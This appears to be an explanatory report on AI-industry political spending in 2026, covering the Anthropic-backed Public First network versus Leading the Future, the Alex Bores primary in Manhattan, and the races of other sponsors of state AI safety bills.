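Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC on May 4, 2026. The company's restriction did not cover his gift, and the Washington Examiner noted that the super PAC could spend the money to support or oppose candidates.

Gifts from Anthropic's chief executive and staff very likely paid for Jobs and Democracy's campaign to elect Alex Bores in the June 23 New York primary, though the company's own gifts could not be used for it. Public First's quarterly report to the FEC (2026) shows that the group raised $3.41 million and spent $3.36 million between April and June. About $3.3 million of that spending went to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios. Four Anthropic employees gave Public First a total of $2.15 million from June 8 to June 11. On June 12, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs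 and Democracy, which was spending heavily on the race.

OpenAI has no recorded gift to Leading the Future, but its president and his wife gave it $25 million in September 2025 and backed out of a second $25 million payment. Anthropic gave $40 million on the condition that the money not be used for elections, while its chief executive gave $1 million without that condition.

People at Anthropic gave about four-fifths of the $3.91 million that Public First received from named donors, according to Transformer's donor list. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend), gave $400,000 to Public First and $100,000 to each of the other two super PACs. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000, and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000. He told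 Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him.

Much less is public about the nonprofit's donors. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by the end of June. If the group had raised $80 million by then, at least $55 million came from donors whom it has not named and who do not appear in the super PACs' filings. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer, citing its general policy.

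### What the network wanted

Anthropic's February statement listed four priorities that it shared with Public First Action:

- Developers of frontier models should tell the public more about how they manage risks.
- Congress should pass a strong federal framework, and federal law should not preempt state AI laws unless it contains stronger safeguards.
- The government should control exports of AI chips to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals.
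- Targeted rules should deal with the nearest serious dangers, which the company named as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) listed much the same policy goals as Public First's network did. Those goals overlapped with Leading the Future's program more than their fight suggests, since both groups wanted a federal framework and spoke of staying ahead of China. But Public First wanted state laws to stand until Congress passed something stronger, whereas important backers of Leading the Future had supported a moratorium on state laws that offered no federal safety standard in return.

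By July, Anthropic was asking for more than disclosure. Its second statement said that "transparency alone is insufficient" because models were improving so fast. The company wanted governments to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and eventually be able to slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Developers of such models would have to test them, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. Anthropic's gift did not commit every candidate Public First supported to these proposals.

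### How it chose candidates

In February 2026 the network announced it would back 30 to 50 Democrats and Republicans in state and federal races. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), it asked candidates to make clear where they stood on AI and hoped to make AI policy a standard campaign topic.

The network chose early on to support Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee. She had turned against the moratorium in 2025, which helped keep state AI laws in force. Supporting her rewarded that decision and showed other Republicans that they could get help if they did the same. The network needed some Republicans to oppose preemption because their party controlled Congress.

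Defending Our Values supported eight Republicans in federal races, according to figures in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, updated on December 1, 2026. It spent the most, $1.49 million, to help Carlos De La Cruz in Texas. It also spent about $1 million for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, a former aide to Stewart who had succeeded him in the House, and $808,000 for Kevin Hern, who was running for the Senate in Oklahoma. In one Florida district, it spent $857,000 for Scott Singer and $740,000 against his rival Daniel Franzese.

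Jobs and Democracy supported five Democrats and opposed one Republican. It spent $15.03 million of its $18.49 million in independent expenditures on Bores's race. Excluding that race, the Republican arm spent more than twice as much as the Democratic one.

Together the two committees supported 13 candidates, well short of 30. The full number was higher because the plan also included state races, such as Blackburn's, which do not appear in FEC reports. The filings don't show what the candidates told the network about AI, so it is hard to judge how strictly the network applied its own test. The newsletter One Thousand Means, commenting on Transformer's article, complained that the network had funded "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans, and that entering contested Democratic primaries was driving away possible allies on the left.

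The super PACs aimed to send politicians a signal as well as to elect particular people. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Leading the Future wanted politicians to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect support. Carson promised that support in June, saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". If legislators believe him, Leading the Future has to spend more to deter them.

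### Other committees on the same side

Some of the money for candidates who favored AI rules bypassed the Public First network. Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, received $790,000 from Anthropic employees, according to Transformer's *Anthropic*. All of it appears to have come from one researcher, Daniel Ziegler, because the records list two versions of the same name. Anthropic employees also gave directly to campaigns within the legal limits, including $263,000 to Bores and about $202,000 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's frontier AI bills and was running for Congress in San Francisco.

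Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, with support from technology workers. It combined AI safety with workers' rights and opposition to billionaires' election spending. It was small, with nearly $400,000 on hand at the end of June.

Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, was less closely tied to the super PACs that favor AI safety rules. He gave more than $100,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC supporting Wiener, and Public First Action gave it $500,000, according to Legis1. Larsen is not among the listed donors to Public First's super PACs, and it is not publicly known whether he gave to the nonprofit itself. Abundant Future was not devoted to AI safety. It also received about $250,000 from Smart Justice California Action Fund, and it spent much of its money attacking one of Wiener's primary opponents.

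In April 2026, Anthropic also registered its own committee, AnthroPAC, an ordinary PAC that can give to candidates of both parties and is funded by voluntary employee contributions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Transformer counted about $360,000 in employee contributions, far less than the company's $40 million.

### Is one company buying the rules it wants?

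Even before Public First began spending, critics accused Anthropic of using safety policy for its own ends. David Sacks, then leading the White House push for preemption, said the company had an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", as 404 Media reported. According to Citation Needed, critics also accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business. Campaign Legal Center counts the company among a very small group of corporations, executives and investors who have a clear interest in AI regulation and are paying to influence it.

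The rules could help Anthropic in several ways. Compulsory safety reports are less of a burden for a developer that already publishes them than for a rival that has to hire people and change its procedures. Chip export controls hold back Chinese competitors. In its July statement, Anthropic also asked for action against distillation attacks, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such action would directly protect Anthropic's product. A company that markets itself as careful also benefits when voters and customers worry about safety.

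In February, Anthropic denied the charge that the policies were for its own benefit, writing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers and said that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, fits that position because, according to 404 Media, it covers AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

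That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups. It is a weaker answer to concerns about competition among the largest companies, because a rule can burden Anthropic and still burden OpenAI or Meta more. The July proposals are better evidence of sincerity, because a government able to block dangerous models could block Anthropic's. But a company that expects to pass the tests might accept that risk if its rivals had to face it too. The export controls and the measures against distillation would help Anthropic's business whatever its motives. None of this shows the rules are bad, since a policy can serve both the public and the company that pays to promote it.

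Kovacevich went further and blamed Anthropic for the whole contest, telling Rogelberg he doubted "any of this would have happened" without the company's efforts to advance state laws. But some legislators wanted such laws before Anthropic firmly supported them. Wiener wrote California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Anthropic gave only tentative support to an amended version.

In public, Carson has argued more from voters' views than from Anthropic's motives. He said in June that voters were "firmly pro-safeguards" and that the political risk now lay in ignoring them. Stewart argued that protecting children and workers, and keeping advanced technology from adversaries such as China, were not partisan causes. They could make a stronger reply by citing the fundraising totals. If the group's figures are right, only a quarter of its money had come from Anthropic by the end of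 June, and about 40% once the second gift is added. But the group would have to name its other donors to show that they are independent of Anthropic, and most of the money from named individuals came from Anthropic's staff.

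## What happened when the industry network tried to defeat Alex Bores?

Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $8.16 million to defeat Alex Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District by about four percentage points on June 23, 2026. The industry gained less from his defeat than it might seem, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the AI safety bill that made Bores a target. Groups that favor AI rules had spent more than twice as much for Bores as Think Big spent against him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent about $10 million supporting Lasher. With so much money spent on the race, both sides could explain the loss in ways that suited them.

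### The candidate and his bill

Bores represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the State Assembly. He has a master's degree in computer science. Before entering politics, he worked as a data scientist, including four years at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies. He says he quit over the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*.

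The House seat was open because Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) reported in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* that the district had more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans. The primary would therefore almost certainly decide who represented it.

Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 covered frontier models that cost more than $100 million in computing and exceeded a set level of computing power, according to a summary by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which the summary defines as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for example from a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers had three main duties:

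- They had to publish a safety plan and share it with the state's homeland security division.
- They had to withhold any model that posed a risk of critical harm.
- They had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or dangerous autonomous behavior, to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could impose penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The duty to withhold was the most demanding because it could keep a finished product off the market, whereas a company can publish a plan and change little else. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version late in 2025. Leading the Future accepted the rewritten law but continued to call Bores's views extreme, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

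Bores's main rivals were hardly better for the industry. Lasher, an Assembly member from the West Side, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, complained that the act was "watered down". Gizmodo suggested that this was why Leading the Future endorsed nobody in the race.

### The attack and the response

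Bores learned of the campaign against him in a phone call on November 16, 2025. He recalled in The Nation that the caller said the super PAC would spend "millions", and that the group raised the figure to at least $10 million three weeks later (Bores, 2026). The network announced the campaign publicly on November 17. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) reported that the network's leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI.

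Bores immediately turned the super PAC's announcement that it would target him into a fundraising appeal, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. The announcement also gave him a campaign theme, and he presented himself as a newcomer who stood up to powerful interests. He promised federal AI rules and an "AI Dividend" of direct payments to Americans whose jobs AI had replaced. By June 4, employees of OpenAI, whose president had helped fund the attacks, had given his campaign $57,500, according to Transformer.

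Bores said in an interview for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that he had guessed the advertisements would have little to do with AI policy. They instead attacked his years at Palantir and connected him with ICE's deportations, a damaging charge in a Democratic primary during Trump's second term. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's announced backers, co-founded Palantir.

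Opponents also attacked Bores over his supporters. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Other candidates repeated the charge in debates. Schlossberg told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" and that the fight had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors.

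The Public First network began supporting Bores in February with a $450,000 purchase, according to *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* (2026). For months Think Big outspent the network's Jobs and Democracy, but Jobs and Democracy moved far ahead in June. The February figure for Think Big comes from its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), and the later figures come from Transformer.

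| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.22 million | $0.45 million |
| About March 10 | $1.95 million | $0.60 million |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
| Final count | $8.16 million | $15.03 million |

Jobs and Democracy reported about $12 million of its $15 million after June 4, less than three weeks before the vote. It bought television, digital and newspaper ads, as well as billboards.

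Cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. The Associated Press described Larsen as an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies involved.

### Who spent what

Published totals for AI money in the race range from about $21 million to $27.4 million. The table lists the main committees separately. Think Big's figure comes from Transformer's *Think Big*, which shows that, of 17 candidates, the committee opposed only Bores. The figures for Lasher's supporters come from *Micah Charles Lasher*, a page of campaign finance data. The figures for some late purchases by the smaller groups come from Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*.

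| Committee | Known backing | Spending in the race | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against Bores** | | | | |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | $8.16 million | December 1 | Transformer |
| **For Bores** | | | | |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First network | $15.03 million | December 1 | Transformer |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | At least $1.98 million | June 4, plus purchases on June 18 and 22 | Transformer; Citation Needed |
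| Dream NYC | Largest known donor is an Anthropic researcher | $1.67 million | June 10 | FEC |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers | $0.29 million | June 18 | Citation Needed |
| **For Lasher** | | | | |
| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | $8.66 million | Mid-June | *Micah Charles Lasher* |
| **Against Lasher** | | | | |
| Nuestro PAC | Not clear from its spending reports | $2.01 million | June 10 | FEC |

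The lowest spending total, roughly $21 million, covers only the two main networks. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First at roughly $13 million and Leading the Future at roughly $8 million. The highest total, $27.41 million, appears in AInauten News' *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of an article in The Verge, and consists of $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him. Three other groups, You Can Push Back, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance, account for about $4 million of the $6 million difference.

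Most of the remaining $2 million comes from different figures for Jobs and Democracy, $13 million and $15 million. The lower figure may leave out purchases that reached the FEC too late, or the higher one may count some purchases more than once. For June 15 to 17, Citation Needed lists six digital purchases by the committee of exactly $294,142 and five of exactly $114,285. If each set were one purchase reported several times, the committee's total would fall by about $1.9 million. But the committee may also have bought the same advertising package repeatedly, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

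Leading the Future claimed that five super PACs had spent $21 million to help Bores, according to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026). Nuestro PAC, which attacked Lasher, and the four committees that supported Bores spent about that much in total, so the network may have counted the attacks on Lasher as help for Bores. Bores said in his concession statement that his opponents had spent over $10 million. That matches what they had pledged, but Think Big reported spending $8.16 million.

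Bloomberg's money should be counted separately because it had no declared connection with AI. He endorsed Lasher, his former aide, on March 12, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 Congress primary* (2026). Early reports put his planned support at up to $5 million, but it reached $10 million. Campbell and Wuthmann put total outside spending at more than $39 million, close to the sum of the wider AI total, Bloomberg's $10 million and Nuestro PAC's $2 million.

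### What the polls showed

The most useful polls date from early March, when the AI super PACs had spent only about $2.55 million on the race. Transformer obtained one from each network for its article *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and the campaign of George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump, had commissioned another. In the table, a dash means Transformer gave no figure.

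| | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action poll, March | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future poll, March | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Conway campaign poll, March | 11% | – | 25% | – |
| Result, June 23 | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% |

Everyone who paid for these polls wanted to influence how donors and reporters saw the race. The Conway poll found similar support for Bores to Leading the Future's poll, which makes the 11% figure somewhat more believable, but Conway also stood to gain if Bores looked weak. Prediction markets had Lasher well ahead at the time.

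AI Directory reported a spring poll, without giving its exact date, that had Schlossberg at 22%, Bores at 19% and Lasher at 14%. By primary day, the latest polls had Bores and Lasher tied, according to Gizmodo. Lasher won by 39.1% to 35%. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported that Nina Schwalbe, little known until late in the race, finished fourth with 7%.

### Did the attacks beat him?

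NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Bores and Lasher would have tied if just over 2% of voters had chosen Bores instead of Lasher, and $8 million of attack ads might well move that many people.

Bores became a serious contender despite the attacks. His support rose by at least 15 points between the March polls and the vote, when Think Big did about three-quarters of its spending. He finished far ahead of Schlossberg and Conway, who were better known when the race began. Leading the Future did not claim credit for his loss. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework.

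The race also had eight candidates, so voters whom the Palantir advertisements turned against Bores could choose Schlossberg, Conway, Schwalbe, Lasher or anyone else in the field. Even an effective campaign against Bores might therefore not help his closest rival.

### Did the attacks lift him?

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores was in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Axios published no poll to support the starting figure, but some of the timing fits Calvin's account. Bores was already a front-runner, according to The Verge, when his campaign bought its first advertisement on May 11, nearly seven months after he entered the race. Most of the money supporting him had not yet arrived, so the fight with the industry is the obvious explanation for how he became well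 known.

The March polls complicate this account because they disagree about how much the backlash had helped Bores. Leading the Future's poll put him at 11% almost four months after the network had named him. If that figure was right, the announcement and the first $2 million of attacks had raised his support only a few points from single digits. He had already at least doubled his support if Public First's figure was the correct one. Each network published the figure that made its own work look better.

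Lasher also gained more than Bores, rising 20 points from Public First's March figure and 33 from Leading the Future's, compared with 15 and 24 for Bores. Crowded primaries often narrow to two candidates as undecided voters make up their minds, so Bores would probably have gained some support in the spring without any attacks. The backlash better explains why he became one of the final two candidates than why his support rose as much as it did.

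### Did the supporting money become a liability?

By June, about $19 million had gone toward supporting Bores, roughly twice what Bloomberg's super PAC spent on Lasher. This support made his main argument against tech billionaires harder to sustain, because a cryptocurrency billionaire and people at an AI company were paying for his advertisements.

Bores answered that the contest was between two ideologies, regulating the powerful or leaving them alone, and that the companies were incidental. Brad Carson of Public First said his group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations, which it has not named, before Anthropic gave its first $20 million.

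The evidence that this lost Bores votes is mostly indirect. His rivals thought the accusation worth repeating in debates, and Lasher criticized both AI companies in his victory speech, which suggests he expected Democrats to dislike either one's involvement. Neither fact shows how many people changed their minds. Bores was level with Lasher in the final polls, though he might have fallen behind if the last $12 million had seriously repelled voters.

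A simpler possibility is that much of the money was wasted. If Calvin's "few thousand votes" meant 4,000, then about 100,000 people voted, and the AI committees spent around $270 per voter. A voter who has already received a dozen mailers about Bores is unlikely to learn much from another one, so even an enormous late spending advantage for Jobs and Democracy could have won few votes.

### Did local endorsements decide it?

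Nadler had represented the West Side for decades and wanted Lasher, his former aide, to succeed him. Lasher had also worked for Hochul, and both she and Bloomberg backed him. So did Mark Levine, the city comptroller, and several influential Democratic clubs, according to Particle.news. Bores had the endorsement of Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent the East Side. Nadler beat Maloney in the 2022 primary after their districts merged, according to Fortune (2026). City & State treated the 2026 result as another West Side win.

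Lasher's campaign clearly thought these connections were his best asset. Campaigns can get around the ban on coordinating with super PACs by posting messages on public web pages for friendly groups to pick up. The Micah Lasher campaign's *Media* page says that Lasher wrote legislation to stop outside super PAC spending, then gives a message about his long career in government and how Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul trusted him.

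The best evidence for the local explanation is that the betting markets favored Lasher in March, before the AI groups had spent a tenth of their eventual total. Rogelberg also wrote, after the vote, that Lasher had been expected to beat Bores. The markets could have been wrong, and Lasher was still behind in two of the polls with published figures for him.

Endorsements from established Democrats were not enough to win elsewhere in New York that night. Moore (2026) reported in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* that two sitting members of Congress lost to candidates backed by Mayor Zohran Mamdani, and that Representative Nydia Velázquez's choice of successor lost to a third. Mamdani endorsed nobody in the 12th District, although he lives there. Lasher therefore had the support of the party's leaders and did not have to run against a candidate backed by Mamdani.

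Local support is still the most convincing explanation of why Lasher, rather than Schlossberg or Conway, beat Bores. But that support came with $10 million of advertising, so the effect of the endorsements is hard to separate from that of Bloomberg's money. A shift of 2% of voters could have reversed the result, so the endorsements, Bloomberg's money and the attacks may each have been necessary to it.

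### What one race can show about cause

The attack on Bores set off much of the activity that helped him. It brought him press coverage and donations, and it gave Larsen and Public First a reason to spend. Its total effect on his share of the vote can be written as

total effect = −*A* + *P* + *S*

where *A* is the support that the hostile advertising cost him, *P* is what he gained from the publicity, and *S* is what he gained from the money that others spent in response. If that money put voters off on balance, *S* is negative.

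Bores's final 35% is consistent with the attack having either helped or hurt him. As an invented example, suppose the advertisements took 6 points from him, while publicity added 5 and the supporting money added 3. The attack then helped him by 2 points, and he would have won 33% without it. If the advertisements instead took 8 points, and publicity and supporting money added 2 each, the attack hurt him by 4 points. He would then have won 39% without it, enough to challenge Lasher for first place.

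A campaign could in principle have estimated *A* or *S* by sending an advertisement to a random half of a list of voters and polling both halves afterward. Regular polls by a neutral organization, beginning before November 17, would have shown when Bores's support rose. Even a good estimate for Manhattan might not apply elsewhere, because the district is unusually wealthy and Democratic, and as of late June this was the only race in which both AI networks had fought over the same candidate.

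The industry spent $8 million attacking Bores, who came within about four points of winning a seat in Congress. His defenders raised more than twice that sum, but they put most of their Democratic spending for the year into this race, and a less famous bill sponsor could not count on the same help.

### A winner with similar views on AI

Whatever its cause, Bores's loss probably made little difference to how Congress will vote on AI. NOTUS reported that Lasher had campaigned mainly on his experience in Democratic politics and on issues such as housing and affordability, but he also promised stronger AI safeguards. After winning, he pledged to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, according to Rogelberg. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's own side would "win either way".

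Public First spent $15 million on the choice between Bores and Lasher partly because Bores could have written AI bills in Congress as well as voted for them. He had technical training, had already taken an AI bill through a legislature, and would have arrived specializing in AI. The group also wanted to send a message to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress said Public First had wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion", and it could not say that about Lasher.

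Leading the Future had removed Bores, the candidate it objected to most, but the seat went to another supporter of the same law. Its spending makes little sense as an attempt to gain a friendly vote from the district and more sense as a deterrent to legislators elsewhere.

Before the primary, Bores warned in The Nation that his defeat would send a "chilling effect" through every statehouse and congressional office. On the night he lost, he said the industry had instead learned "how ready people are to push back". Both statements served his cause at the time, and neither is evidence of what other legislators concluded.

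In his June victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children. He won the general election in November and will take the seat in January 2027.

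## What happened to other state lawmakers who sponsored AI safety bills?

Leading the Future's federal committees reported spending money to defeat only one sponsor of a state AI safety bill, Alex Bores. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a House seat in November 2026 with $3.5 million in support from Public First. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, faced pressure from the White House rather than a super PAC, and won a state Senate seat. Meta ran its own super PACs in state races, but their known spending supported candidates rather than attacking them. Federal records don't include most of the money spent in state races, so other sponsors may have faced attacks that drew little national attention.

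### Scott Wiener's two bills

Fortune traces AI companies' serious involvement in elections to 2024, when Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It then had to test whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required annual outside audits of compliance and allowed the state attorney general to sue.

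The State Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 16, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Opponents included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represented San Francisco in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a model's size and cost were poor measures of its danger, and asked a group of experts to propose workable rules.

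Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, required less. Wiener's office described it as turning safety practices that leading developers had already adopted voluntarily into legal duties. Large frontier developers must publish an account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and another report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut a model down, and it doesn't let the state stop a release.

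Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's rivals in the House primary, called the result "practically meaningless". According to New India Abroad, he said that Wiener had weakened the rules after meeting AI lobbyists and that the industry was now rewarding him with a super PAC. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, but the veto is enough to explain the difference, since it showed that Newsom would not sign the stronger version. Chakrabarti also treated AI donors as a single lobby, but the AI group known to have paid into a pro-Wiener super PAC was Public First Action, Leading the Future's rival.

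### Why the industry network left Wiener alone

Think Big reported opposing only Bores, although Wiener also looked like an obvious target. Wiener had written the bill that started the dispute over AI safety regulation. He entered his House race in October 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025). That was a month before Leading the Future named Bores as a target. Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates by July, according to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. The article mentions no candidate other than Bores whom the network opposed.

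One explanation is the timing of the two men's bills. SB 53 was already law when Wiener announced his campaign, so attacking him could not stop it. The governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act when the network announced its campaign against Bores, so attacking him might have influenced her rewrite of the bill as well as the election.

Wiener was also a stronger candidate, so an attack on him was more likely to fail. By the summer of 2026, the Bores race had shown how much publicity and money an attack could bring its target.

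By the autumn, the industry also had little to gain from beating Wiener. California puts the top two primary finishers on the November ballot regardless of party, and his opponent was another Democrat, Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (Miller, 2026) reported that in a debate, the two clashed over who would regulate AI more aggressively. Replacing Wiener with Chan would not have given the industry a friendlier vote, although it would have kept an experienced author of AI bills out of Congress.

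### What Public First's $3.5 million did

Public First Action had given $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that supported Wiener. On October 13, three weeks before the election, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) cited Punchbowl News in reporting that the nonprofit had put in another $3 million. The $3.5 million total was the second-largest amount the network was known to have spent on a candidate, after its spending on Bores.

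The second payment does not seem to have gone through Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic super PAC. That PAC reported only $3.46 million in independent expenditures outside the Bores race, and about $1.6 million of that supported Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, which leaves too little for a $3 million purchase for Wiener. The nonprofit probably paid an outside group, as it had with Abundant Future, and totals that count only the network's three super PACs leave this money out. Anthropic's conditions barred the use of its $40 million for this purpose.

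Before the October payment, Wiener led Chan in fundraising by $3 million overall, although Chan had raised more than he did from July through September, according to *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026). The payment was about as large as that lead. Zhou noted that it might exceed everything Chan's campaign had received, excluding independent expenditures.

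Chan also used it to question Wiener's independence in a debate, and he answered that he had actually regulated AI (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Bores had faced the same accusation in New York, but Wiener could point to a law in force that he had written.

Chan conceded on November 4, when Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5%, according to *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026). Ballots counted later may have changed those figures slightly. Wiener won even though Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (CBS News, 2026).

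Three weeks of extra advertising is unlikely to explain an 11-point margin for a well-known candidate who was already better funded. The money probably made a likely win safer. It also let Public First show legislators in other states that someone who wrote a frontier AI law could get large-scale help. The group's help had not been enough for Bores to win.

### Doug Fiefia and the White House

Fiefia, who had worked in the technology industry, joined the Utah House of Representatives in 2025. His bill, HB 286, would have required developers of frontier models to publish plans for protecting the public and children, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt testified for it at the Capitol on January 27, 2026, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*.

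The White House pressed Fiefia to drop the bill. Fiefia refused and spent months publicly criticizing the administration's position. Axios called the bill an early target of the administration's campaign against state AI regulation, which Trump had set out in his December 2025 executive order.

The bill nevertheless appears to have failed. A 2026 KSL story described the White House as having "knocked down" a shield Utah had built against AI harm, and in June Fiefia was talking about continuing his AI work in the state Senate. If the White House did stop the bill, it did so without changing the sponsor's mind. A bill also needs the support of committee chairs, legislative leaders and a governor, any of whom may be easier to discourage than its author. Studies of deterrence that look only at whether sponsors give up would miss the effect on these other officials.

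Unlike a super PAC, the White House can put pressure on lawmakers without paying for advertising. That pressure is most threatening to Republicans, whose primary voters mostly support the president. Fiefia took that risk in the same year he challenged a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay.

He beat McCay in the June 23 primary, a victory that KSL called decisive. This won him only the Republican nomination, although Axios reported that week that he had "won election" to the state Senate. In preliminary results from the November 3 general election, he led the Democrat A. Dane Anderson by about 55% to 45%.

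During the campaign, Fiefia denounced AI super PACs and what Axios called "tech oligarch" money. That message may have helped him, but other powerful Utah Republicans also lost that night. The best known was Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate. Ballard (2026), in *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, reported that anger over data centers contributed to Adams's defeat. Voters opposed to incumbents or data centers might have chosen Fiefia without knowing anything about HB 286. His two victories suggest that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and survive, but they are weaker evidence that voters rewarded him for it.

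Neither AI network is known to have spent money on his race. By June 9, however, the two had together put more than $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026).

### Why state races are cheap and hard to track

Leading the Future could easily have afforded to attack Fiefia. Adams's primary against Stephanie Hollist was expensive for Utah because he led the state Senate, yet the two candidates together spent only about $1 million. *More than $1 million spent in primary that ousted Stuart Adams* (Schott, 2026) reports that Adams spent $719,143 and lost to Hollist, who spent $297,000. Think Big spent eight times their combined total on its campaign against Bores.

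The main reason for the difference is district size. An average US House district has about 760,000 residents, compared with about 113,000 in a Utah Senate district and 109,000 in an Illinois House district. A state legislative campaign can reach most of the likely primary voters with mail, phone calls and volunteers, and may not need television. Fiefia credited more than 100 volunteers who knocked on doors, made calls and distributed yard signs.

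Many state legislative districts are small, but state Senate districts in Texas and California each have more than 900,000 residents, more than a U.S. House district. Campaigns there can cost much more.

The FEC collects reports only on federal elections. A committee that spends on a race for governor or state legislature generally reports to an agency in that state, and disclosure forms, deadlines and rules vary by state. If a federal super PAC gives money to a state committee, the super PAC's FEC report shows the transfer, but the state committee's filings have to be checked to see which candidates it then helped or attacked.

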